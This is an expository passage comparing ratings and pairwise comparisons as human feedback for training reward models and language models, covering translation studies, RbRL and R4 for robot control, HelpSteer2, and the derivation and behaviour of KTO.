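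For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected both ratings and rankings. Annotators scored the overall quality of outputs from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output followed the instruction, made something up or gave harmful advice. They also ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. The reward model learned only from the rankings.

Ranking is efficient because a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs. Nine scores can also be turned into pairs, but on a seven-point scale at least two of the replies must tie. But a reward model trained on pairs has no natural zero, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the model's scores so that the answers written by annotators averaged 0. The annotators' quality scores could have given each reply an absolute level. The team could have trained a second reward model on those scores and compared the two, but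 the paper describes only the model trained on rankings.

### eBay customers rate translations

Meanwhile, researchers in machine translation had been testing ratings, because a translation service, like a chatbot, normally shows each user only one version. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used ratings from eBay, which translated product titles from English into Spanish. Customers who moved the mouse over a title saw the original and were invited to rate the translation out of five stars. The data contained about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half the titles were rated five stars.

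Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average ratings had effectively no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). One title, which listed three varieties of bean seed, got one star from customers and 4.66 from the experts.

The team then trained a translation system on the star ratings, using a method that makes highly rated translations more likely. They measured the results with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and phrases it shares with a human translation.

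| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None on eBay titles | 28.4 |
| Customers' stars as rewards | 28.2 |
| The same stars, randomly reassigned | 28.2 |
| Imitating five-star translations only | 34.4 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.2 |
| Imitating all the translations, whatever their stars | 34.5 |

The star ratings worked no better than random numbers. Imitation helped a great deal, but only because the system had not been trained on product titles before. Choosing only the five-star examples made no significant difference.

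Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues had more success with customers' behavior. When a shopper searches in Spanish, eBay translates the query and finds products, and the shopper clicks on one of the translated titles. The team rewarded the system for using the shopper's search words in that title. The share of search words that appeared in the translated titles rose to 68%, compared with 63% for imitation alone. BLEU rose only from 34.4 to 34.5, so most of the improvement in general quality again came from training on product titles.

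Customers had no instructions about what three or four stars meant. They may have been rating the product, its photograph or the whole purchase, and some may have been mischievous. But the experts agreed poorly with one another even with instructions. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is a harsh measure for star ratings because it treats four stars against five as no closer than one against five. Still, many eBay titles are strings of keywords rather than sentences, and even professionals found them hard to score.

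### Recruited raters use both formats

The failure could have come from the five-point scale or from the people using it. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested the scale with better raters and easier text. Two systems translated sentences from German TED talks into English, and the researchers chose 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed in quality. Sixteen university students, all fluent in both languages, rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Another 14 compared them in pairs, choosing the better one or "no preference". Some items appeared twice to test each rater's consistency.

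They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is how much raters disagree about the same item. $D_e$ is how much they would disagree if someone shuffled all the judgments among the items. The disagreement between two ratings is their squared difference. If this averages 1 for two ratings of the same translation and 2 for two ratings picked at random, alpha is 0.5. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

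| Alpha | Ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters, everyone included | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after adjusting for each rater's scale | 0.28 | – |
| Between the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16) | 0.39 (5 of 14) |
| Between all raters, on the less disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Raters with themselves, on average | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The adjustment accounts for harsh and generous raters by subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by the standard deviation of that person's ratings. If both standard deviations are 1, a 3 from someone who averages 2 and a 5 from someone who averages 4 both become +1.

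The largest gap in the table, 0.51 against 0.39, favors ratings, but it depends on how raters were filtered. It compares the most self-consistent half of one group with about a third of the other, chosen with different cutoffs. When the researchers removed disputed translations instead of inconsistent raters, pairs scored slightly higher. Individual raters were also more consistent with themselves on pairs, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the two formats seem about equally reliable, as Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler also conclude. Raters found the pairwise task a little easier, giving it 5.7 against 4.8 for the rating task on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy).

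People rating translations found it hard to weigh one kind of error against another, for example in a long sentence with a single serious mistake. People comparing them had trouble when both translations were similar or equally bad, and the "no preference" button didn't let them say whether both were good or both were poor.

### Which judgments trained the better translator?

The researchers then trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the pairwise comparisons. To avoid overfitting, they added 90,000 automatically scored translations of other texts. They measured how the models' scores for 1,314 new translations correlated with the amount of editing each translation would need to match a human version. Better translations need less editing, so a good reward model should have a strongly negative correlation. The correlation was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13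 for the one trained on comparisons. Both are weak, but ratings were easier to learn from.

This advantage more likely came from the amount of information than from human consistency. The same 800 translations provide 800 numbers but only 400 choices. Human consistency probably mattered little, because the correlations were −0.26 and −0.13 when the researchers replaced the people with an automatic score, which makes no careless errors. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler suspect that both models, especially the one trained on pairs, overfitted the small dataset.

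Finally, they used each reward model in reinforcement learning to improve a translation system that had never seen TED talks.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None on TED talks | 27.0 |
| The 800 human ratings used directly as rewards | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on pairs | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 |
| Reward model trained on the 8 most consistent raters | 28.1 |

Ratings did better by 0.3 points, a small but statistically significant difference. Training on human translations of TED talks, by contrast, could add up to 7 points. Using the reward model also improved translation more than using the 800 ratings directly, because the model could score translations that nobody had rated.

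Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler argue that reliable feedback leads to better reward models and then to better translations. The last row of the table doesn't support this. Keeping only the most consistent raters raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.51 but didn't improve the translations. However, the translations were as good with half the ratings as with all of them, so the ratings' greater reliability may have made up for their smaller number.

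A five-point scale can therefore produce a useful training signal for text. The students knew both languages, weren't shopping, and rated enough translations for the researchers to correct for their rating habits. The eBay customers may have differed in all three respects. The texts also differed, so it is unclear from the two studies how much of the failure was due to the customers and how much to the product titles.

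### Ratings and rankings of the same replies

Neither translation study tested whether the two formats favor the same texts. Bansal, Dang and Grover did so for chatbot replies in *Peering Through Preferences*. Thirteen annotators rated individual replies from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the same replies in 500 pairs, with "equal" as an option. If one reply in a pair had a higher rating, the researchers counted it as preferred. The ratings and comparisons disagreed in 59.4% of the pairs. When GPT-3.5 did both tasks for 42,000 pairs, its ratings and comparisons disagreed in 58%. The paper's introduction swaps these two numbers, but its results table shows the higher one for the human annotators.

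The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. Most of these disagreements, about 45% of all pairs, were cases where one format showed a tie and the other showed a preference. The formats showed opposite preferences in only 14.2% of pairs.

People also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal, Dang and Grover compared one person's choice with the majority choice of three others, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%, and agreement between ratings and rankings, scored the same way, was about 63%. Changing the format therefore caused roughly as much disagreement as changing the person. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the ratings and rankings each combined three people's judgments, which should make them steadier than one person's. The format probably has some effect. In one case, the raters marked down a dense reply for not following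 the instructions, while the people comparing replies preferred it because the other one seemed dull.

The researchers also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings. For each prompt, a chatbot wrote 64 replies, and the researchers used the one the reward model scored highest. Human judges compared these replies with those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The chatbot's win rate was 33.9% without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on rankings. When people rated the replies separately, the gains were nearly equal, at 5 points with the ratings model and 4.3 with the rankings model.

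Bansal, Dang and Grover conclude that evaluating reward models in one feedback format favors the model trained on that format. The evidence is much stronger for rankings than for ratings, where the gap was only 0.7 points. This makes it harder to judge the field's choice of comparisons, because developers usually measured success by asking people to compare replies. Such a test may favor models trained on comparisons.

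### BlenderBot 3 collects ratings from the public

In 2022, Meta put a chatbot on a public web page and collected binary ratings from its users, who were neither paid nor trained to judge it. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which had 175 billion parameters and could search the internet and remember earlier conversations. The team planned to use data from users' conversations to keep improving the model, and to publish the data so that others could do the same.

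Unlike eBay's star ratings, a rating of a chatbot's reply concerns what the person came for. But the visitors had no training in how to judge replies, and a developer would know little about why any of them pressed a button. Shuster and colleagues report that people judged BlenderBot 3 better than its predecessors. They tested the model as released, before the planned learning from its public conversations, so the result doesn't show whether the ratings were useful for training.

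### Was the choice of comparisons justified?

Comparisons were a sensible choice for paid annotators. They were slightly easier to make than ratings, needed no correction for harsh or generous raters, and worked well enough to produce InstructGPT. But developers had little evidence that comparisons were better. The best direct test on text slightly favored ratings, but it involved only 30 students and the gains in translation quality were small. The chatbot test favored rankings, but its reward models were trained on feedback from GPT-3.5 rather than from people. A closer test on modern language models came later, with Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset.

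The eBay results are a good reason to distrust customer ratings, but they don't show that comparisons would have worked better. A customer who ignores the translation when giving stars could just as easily ignore it when choosing between two titles.

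## 2023 to 2026: reward models learn from scores

Christiano and colleagues had people compare short video clips of simulated robots because they found comparisons more consistent than scores. White, Wu and colleagues used the same kind of clips in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) but asked people to rate them one at a time. Their method, RbRL, trains a reward model on the ratings, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the robot to earn the predicted reward. All the experiments were control tasks, in which a program moves the joints of a simulated body, and none involved a language model.

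White and colleagues objected that comparisons don't show how much better one response is than the other or how good the two are overall, and that each choice gives only one bit of information.

### How RbRL learns from rated clips

A person watches a clip of one or two seconds and puts it in one of $n$ classes, numbered from 0 (worst) to $n-1$ (best). With three classes, these might be "bad", "neutral" and "good". The reward model predicts a reward for each moment of the clip $\sigma$, and the discounted sum of these is the clip's predicted return, $\hat R(\sigma)$. Training has to make the predicted returns fit the classes, which takes four steps:

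1. Rescale the predicted returns in the batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the rescaled value $\tilde R(\sigma)$.
2. Sort the clips by $\tilde R$ and draw boundaries $B_0 = 0, B_1, \dots, B_n = 1$ so that each class contains as many clips as the person put in it. Each inner boundary lies halfway between the two clips on either side.
3. Compute the probability that the person would put a clip in class $i$:

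$$Q_\sigma(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_i)(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_j)(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_{j+1})}}$$

4. Adjust the reward model to make the person's actual ratings more probable. For a clip rated $c$, this means making $-\log Q_\sigma(c)$ small.

The product in the exponent is negative when the clip's value lies between the two boundaries and positive when it lies outside them. Because of the minus sign in front of $k$, the class that the clip falls into gets the highest probability. A larger $k$ raises that probability.

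Suppose that the model predicts returns of 2, 4, 5, 9, 11 and 12 for six clips. These become 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The person called three clips bad, one neutral and two good, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 0.8. The clip at 0.7 then has these probabilities:

| Class | Range | Probability with $k$ = 30 | Probability with $k$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 to 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Neutral | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
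| Good | 0.8 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

When $k$ is 30, the loss is 0.21 if the person rated this clip neutral. If the person rated it good, the loss is 1.71, and training raises the clip's predicted return.

Setting the boundaries from the class counts is a simple way to allow for harsh raters. If someone rated five of the six clips bad and one good, the upper boundary of "bad" would rise to 0.95, and a predicted value of 0.7 would then fit a bad rating.

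### Ratings against comparisons in control tasks

White and colleagues first tested RbRL with a program in place of the person. It used the true reward and evenly spaced thresholds to rate clips. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, RbRL improved with more rating classes, and with five or six it beat a method trained on comparisons. On Quadruped, which has four legs, RbRL did better than the comparison-trained method with two or three classes but got worse as the number rose. They suspect that the evenly spaced thresholds suited Quadruped badly.

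To test how many rating classes work best, one of the researchers rated clips of Cheetah, a running robot, using between two and eight classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. Finer scales may be harder to use consistently, since it is hard to tell a 5 from a 6 out of eight. The evidence is thin because the test had only one rater and three training runs for each number of classes.

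The main human study had 20 participants and tested only binary ratings. Each participant spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. Seven trained Cheetah, seven trained a swimming robot, and six tried to teach a hopping robot to do a backflip. Ratings worked about as well as comparisons for Cheetah and somewhat better for the swimmer. The hopping robot learned the backflip with both methods.

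One person's ratings produced a Cheetah with a final reward below −10, when most other runs ended above 20. White and colleagues therefore also plotted the three most successful participants in each task, and for these people ratings clearly did better. This is weak evidence because the researchers picked the participants after seeing the results. A method for the public also has to work when people misunderstand the task.

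Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. A comparison took about 60% longer than a rating, and for Cheetah more than twice as long, because the clips in a pair often looked very similar. But each comparison involves two clips, so participants judged more clips a minute when comparing (about 17) than when rating (about 14).

In the questionnaires, participants described comparisons as more demanding and more discouraging than ratings, and thought they had done better with ratings. They liked the two methods equally, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. The students who judged translations for Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler had found comparisons slightly easier, so which format is easier probably depends on the material. Two translations that differ in a single obvious word are easier to compare than two clips of a robot stumbling.

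RbRL also has trouble when most clips get the same rating. This happens early in training, when nearly everything the robot does is bad. If every clip gets the same rating, the reward model learns almost nothing about which ones are better. White and colleagues suggest using ratings first, to learn roughly what is good, and comparisons later, to make finer distinctions.

### Tuning RbRL

In the simulated tests, the best number of classes varied by task, and a developer wouldn't know it in advance. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) tried to make the results less sensitive to this choice. They tested eight changes, including a different probability formula, different values of $k$ and standard adjustments to the neural network. A program generated all the ratings, and the researchers describe the study as a work in progress.

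They recommend setting $k$ near 1, which gave the best result in four of six tests of the original formula. That result is slightly surprising because the probabilities in the example above are almost equal at that value. With all the recommended settings, RbRL did at least as well as before on Walker, and its results varied less with the number of classes.

The largest reported gain may come mostly from an unusually poor starting point. With two classes, changing the activation function (the formula each unit in the network applies to its input) raised Cheetah's score from 130 to almost 300. But in the study's tables of other two-class Cheetah tests, every setting scored above 350.

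Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reward model on the ratings as before, but also used the ratings in a term meant to push the policy away from clips below the top class, most strongly from the worst. Their method scored higher than RbRL in 22 of 24 combinations of task and number of classes, although many of the gaps were small. The largest gain, 226% on Quadruped with five classes, may be a mistake, because the score behind it, 742.05 ± 50.99, is identical to the one listed for Walker with four classes.

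### Learning from the order of the classes

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, replaced the RbRL loss altogether. Their method, R4, takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and compares each clip's rank with its class:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\mathrm{rank}(\sigma_i) - c_i\big)^2$$

Suppose a person rates three clips 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The model ranks the best clip correctly but swaps the other two, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they provide no useful gradient for training. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which change gradually as the predicted returns change.

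This removes the need for boundaries, and the number of classes can change during training. Kharyal and colleagues also object that RbRL pulls all the clips in a class towards the middle of its range, even though two clips rated "good" may not be equally good. The objection is fair for classes in the middle of the scale but not for the top class. The squared terms in the RbRL formula cancel, so the probability of "good" in the earlier example keeps rising until the clip's value reaches 1.

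With error-free ratings, R4's loss is provably lowest for exactly those reward functions that rank every clip in a higher class above every clip in a lower one. When ratings contain errors, R4 fits the average rating a clip would get, so it still learns the right order as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. Policy-dependent feedback could break this condition because it shifts ratings systematically, and those shifts don't average out.

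R4 uses only the order of the classes. A person rates each clip alone, but the reward model learns from a ranking, much as it would from comparisons.

Kharyal and colleagues first tested R4 with simulated ratings. On six robot tasks, they compared it with RbRL and three methods that learn from comparisons, running each method five times per task. They report that R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods in three tasks and reached a higher final score in four tasks. At the significance threshold they chose, the results in their appendix support the claim about learning speed in only one task, in which a humanoid robot learns to stand.

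The significance test of final scores also seems to overstate the evidence for R4. In one walking task, R4 averaged 737 and its closest rival 627, with standard deviations of 173 and 199. The appendix gives a p-value of 0.005, but five runs per method with those averages and standard deviations would give a p-value of nearly 0.4. The averages still mostly favor R4.

The study with people is more convincing. Eight participants rated clips of a robot arm, a hopping robot or both, on scales they chose themselves, with between 4 and 12 classes. Some put only one clip in a class. Kharyal and colleagues trained both methods on 100 ratings per person for each robot. On the hopping task, R4 averaged 1,410 and RbRL 724, and R4 also did significantly better with the arm. Participants reported a low workload, averaging 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they didn't also compare clips, so the study doesn't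 show whether rating or comparing is easier.

### SteerLM and scores for several qualities

In 2023, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia used ratings to train language models in a different way, with a method called SteerLM. People first score replies on several qualities, such as helpfulness and humor. A model learns to predict these scores and uses its predictions to label large collections of existing conversations. Developers then fine-tune a language model on the conversations, with the scores written into the prompt. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses a SteerLM-style model as a baseline and puts a list of attributes and their levels in front of each question.

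With SteerLM, the language model learns what a reply with high helpfulness and low verbosity looks like, and a user can later request such a reply by entering those scores. SteerLM needs no reinforcement learning because the score is an instruction to the model instead of a reward. *HelpSteer* (2023) introduced a dataset of human scores for this method and applied the method to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

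*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the fine-tuned model it was compared with, while DPO stayed close. That version differed from the original SteerLM in several ways, including how it collected scores, and these differences may explain some of the drift.

The scores also turned out to be useful for training ordinary reward models. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two replies each, and at least three annotators scored every reply. Their reward model outputs five numbers, one for each quality. Training shrinks the squared difference between these numbers and the annotators' scores:

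$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a=1}^{5}\big(\hat s_a(x,y) - s_a\big)^2$$

Here $s_a$ is the annotators' score for quality $a$, and $\hat s_a(x,y)$ is the prediction for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. Statisticians call this method regression. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, the predictions have a fixed zero, so a developer can use them to compare replies to different prompts.

Reliable scores were hard to get. Annotators' agreement on helpfulness was only 0.47 at first, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes larger disagreements more. Clarifying the guidelines, adding annotators and removing unreliable ones raised it to 0.71, and dropping disputed replies raised it to 0.79. In total, Wang and colleagues and their contractor threw out about half of the annotations.

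Annotators also scored the two replies to a prompt one after the other. Wang and colleagues chose this method because it helped annotators give a much better reply a much higher score. The ratings are absolute in form, but the annotators, unlike most chatbot users, had another reply to compare with.

The reward models did well on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two replies higher. A model based on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2 but only 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer data, which had one annotator per reply. Both versions were trained with regression on the same five qualities, so the format of the feedback can't explain the difference. Having more annotators per reply may have helped, but HelpSteer2 also contained better replies and more varied prompts.

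### Ratings and preferences for the same replies

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released preferences collected alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings, to allow a direct comparison of the two formats. Annotators scored both replies, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't call a tie but could reject both replies as invalid. After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained.

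The two kinds of judgment matched closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference between the two helpfulness scores. *Peering Through Preferences* had found much more disagreement, but its ratings and comparisons came from different groups of people. Here annotators gave both judgments in a single sitting, and the researchers had removed the most disputed cases.

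The preferences still contained finer distinctions than the helpfulness scores. When both replies had the same score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Agreement was 0.88 for preferences and 0.79 for helpfulness scores, but the preference figure excludes the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. With those pairs included, it was 0.84.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. One version of Bradley-Terry training used only which reply was preferred. A second, which they call Scaled Bradley-Terry, multiplied the loss on each pair by 1, 2 or 3, with 1 for a slightly better reply and 3 for a much better one.

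| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings: all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings: helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Preferences: winner only | 91.5 |
| Preferences: winner and strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then winner only | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then winner and strength | 93.7 |

Ratings and preferences were about equally good once the preferences included their strength. The gap between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to mean much. Ignoring the strength lowered the score by 1.2 points, which fits Whitfill and Slocum's argument that training needs information about how much better a reply is. Using both kinds of data gave the best result, which a further adjustment raised to 94.1. Wang and colleagues used the resulting reward model to train a chatbot that led Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, in October 2024.

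A reward model trained on helpfulness scores alone also did slightly better than one trained on all five qualities. The HelpSteer2 team had argued that separate scores for each quality help a reward model, for example by teaching it to distinguish a long reply from a good one. This result doesn't support that claim, at least on RewardBench.

The experiment is the best evidence so far that ratings can train a reward model as well as comparisons can. It also understates what ratings might add, because RewardBench only tests whether a reward model gives the better of two replies to the same prompt a higher score. The model gets no credit for giving both replies low scores when both are poor. However, the ratings were carefully filtered and came from paid annotators who saw both replies. In early tests, Wang and colleagues found that turning the ratings into pairs by subtracting one score from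 the other produced weaker Bradley-Terry models, so one format cannot simply replace the other.

A language model can also score replies by checking them against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. A rubric replaces one vague judgment with several narrower ones, which might reduce the trouble with small differences that *Pairwise or Pointwise?* identified in machine judges' scores. But people don't always agree more on narrow questions. HelpSteer2's human annotators agreed much less about coherence (0.43) than about overall helpfulness (0.79), perhaps because nearly all the replies were coherent, which left little to distinguish them.

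## 2024: KTO learns from replies labelled desirable or undesirable

HelpSteer2's annotators saw two replies to each prompt, but a chatbot user normally sees only one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a prompt, a single reply and a label of "desirable" or "undesirable". Like DPO, it trains the language model without a separate reward model. Ethayarajh and colleagues derived its formula from prospect theory, which describes how people value gains and losses.

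### Prospect theory

People often depart from the standard economic account of choosing between gambles, in which a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the gamble with the highest total. Someone with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of winning nothing might give up the gamble for $60, although it is worth $80 on average.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, explain such choices with two functions. The weighting function describes how people distort probabilities, for example by giving too much weight to small ones. The value function describes how good or bad an outcome feels. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point $z_0$, such as the money they have now, instead of looking at their total wealth. For a typical person the value function is

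$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0 - z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

The two numbers are medians from experiments in which people put a price on monetary gambles. Because the exponent is below 1, people are less sensitive to changes further from the reference point. A gain of $100 has a value of 57.5, and a gain of $200 has a value of 105.9, which is less than double. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion by making a loss count 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, so a loss of $100 has a value of −129.5. If we ignore the weighting function, this person would risk $100 on a coin toss only for a prize of at least $251.

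### From gambles to replies

To apply this to language models, Ethayarajh and colleagues had to decide what counts as an outcome, what the reference point is, and what shape the value function has.

The outcome is the reward implied by the language model's own probabilities, as in DPO:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

An implied reward of 3 means that the policy is about 20 times as likely as the reference model to write the reply.

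The reference point is the average implied reward of the replies the policy itself would write. That average is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model:

$$z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\big)$$

Unlike DPO, KTO has no rejected reply to compare with, so Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a reply against all the replies they have seen.

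For the value function, they replaced the power of 0.88, which makes training difficult, with the logistic function $\sigma$. It also flattens out on both sides of the reference point. They replaced the 2.25 with two weights, $\lambda_D$ for desirable replies and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

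$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\lambda_y - v(x,y)\,]$$

Here $\lambda_y$ is whichever weight belongs to the reply's label. Subtracting the value from it only keeps the loss from being negative.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, both weights are 1, the implied reward is 3 and the reference point is 1. Then $\beta(r_\theta - z_0)$ is 0.2. If the reply is desirable, its value is $\sigma(0.2) = 0.55$ and the loss is 0.45. If it is undesirable, its value is $\sigma(-0.2) = 0.45$ and the loss is 0.55. The loss is lower for a desirable reply because training has increased this reply's probability more than that of the model's replies in general, which is an improvement only if the reply is desirable. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the loss is 0.5 for either label.

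### Estimating the reference point from mismatched replies

To compute $z_0$ exactly, a developer would have to generate new replies throughout training, which is slow. KTO uses replies that are already in the batch and matches each one with the wrong prompt:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

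KTO pairs each prompt in a batch of $m$ examples with the next example's reply, and the last prompt with the first reply. In a batch with a recipe question, a tax question and a request for a poem, KTO computes the implied reward of the tax reply as an answer to the recipe question, of the poem as an answer to the tax question, and of the recipe as an answer to the request for a poem. If these rewards are 2, 1.5 and −0.5, the reference point for all three examples is their average, 1. If the average is negative, KTO uses 0, because a KL divergence can't be negative.

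Ethayarajh and colleagues don't use the correctly matched replies because people often chose them as especially good or bad examples, so those replies' implied rewards can be extreme. They acknowledge that their estimate is biased, but argue that a person's own reference point would be biased too, since people give too much weight to replies they have recently judged. This isn't a very good defense, because they don't show that the two biases go in the same direction.

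If the model has had supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable replies, the estimate soon approaches zero. A developer can then set it to zero and skip the extra computation.

### How a label changes the model

A training step on one reply changes the model's weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \pm\,\alpha\,\lambda_y\,\beta\;\sigma(\beta z)\big(1 - \sigma(\beta z)\big)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad z = r_\theta(x,y) - z_0$$

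The sign is plus for a desirable reply and minus for an undesirable one. The update is close to the COACH rule for training a robot with buttons. Removing $\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)(1-\sigma(\beta z))$ leaves the COACH update for a press of +1 or −1.

The factor $\sigma(\beta z)(1-\sigma(\beta z))$ is largest, at 0.25, when the reply is exactly at the reference point. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it falls as follows:

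| Distance from the reference point | Factor, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 30 | 18% |
| 60 | 1% |

Modest changes in the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) can produce a distance of 60, because the implied reward of a reply is a sum over all its tokens. If a reply has 300 tokens and each has become 18% less likely on average, its implied reward is about −60.

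KTO therefore learns almost nothing from replies that the policy already treats as very good or very bad compared with its usual output. This can filter out noise. If a user accidentally gives a thumbs-up to a rude reply, but many other examples have taught the model to avoid rudeness, the reply falls far below the reference point and the mistaken label has almost no effect. DPO, by contrast, makes its largest corrections to pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order.

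But the same factor shrinks when the label is right and the model finds the reply hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may underfit for this reason, and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the factor at a distance of 60 is still 92% of its peak. These changes also give mistaken labels more influence. The filter doesn't work at the very start of training either, because every reply then has an implied reward of zero and gets full weight.

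The label alone determines whether a reply becomes more or less likely, and the reference point affects only the size of the update. KTO therefore doesn't solve the problem of unpaired data described at the start. A fair thumbs-down on the reply worth 2 still moves the model towards the reply worth 1. The reference point can't prevent this because it is a single number for the whole batch, and it measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, not how good its replies are.

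### Unequal numbers of good and bad labels

People rarely give equal numbers of positive and negative labels. If $n_D$ replies are desirable and $n_U$ are undesirable, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

If a dataset has ten undesirable replies for every desirable one, $\lambda_U$ stays at 1 and $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. If 69.8% of the replies are desirable, matching the share of positive rewards that people gave Sophie, the simulated robot cook, $\lambda_D$ could stay at 1 and $\lambda_U$ should be between about 1.5 and 2.3.

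The range comes from experiments, not from prospect theory. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on one group of datasets and 1 to 1 on another. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, recommends a ratio between those two.

KTO is very sensitive to the learning rate, the size of each training step, and recommendations for it also differ. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 0.000005, ten times the usual rate for DPO. Hugging Face advises that the rate should typically not exceed 0.000001 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If the rate is too high, training lowers the probability of desirable replies along with undesirable ones.

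### Rewards of +1 and −1

KTO grew out of a simpler experiment on what Ethayarajh and colleagues call human-aware losses. A training loss is human-aware if it applies a value function to the difference between a reply's reward and an average reward, which serves as the reference point. The value function can't fall as the reward rises, and its slope can't increase as the reward moves further above the reference point. It doesn't have to be steeper below that point than above it. DPO and the loss used in PPO both qualify.

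To test whether belonging to this class helps, they trained seven models with four existing methods. The models were four sizes of Pythia, from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three sizes of Llama, from 7 to 30 billion. The data combined three public collections of preferences: Anthropic's HH, Stanford Human Preferences and OpenAssistant. GPT-4 then judged each model's replies against replies from the datasets on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

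Of the four methods, DPO and a simplified version of PPO were human-aware, while conditional fine-tuning and SLiC were not. Conditional fine-tuning puts a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of each reply, so it resembles SteerLM with only two levels. SLiC trains the model to prefer the better reply by a fixed margin and adds ordinary next-word training.

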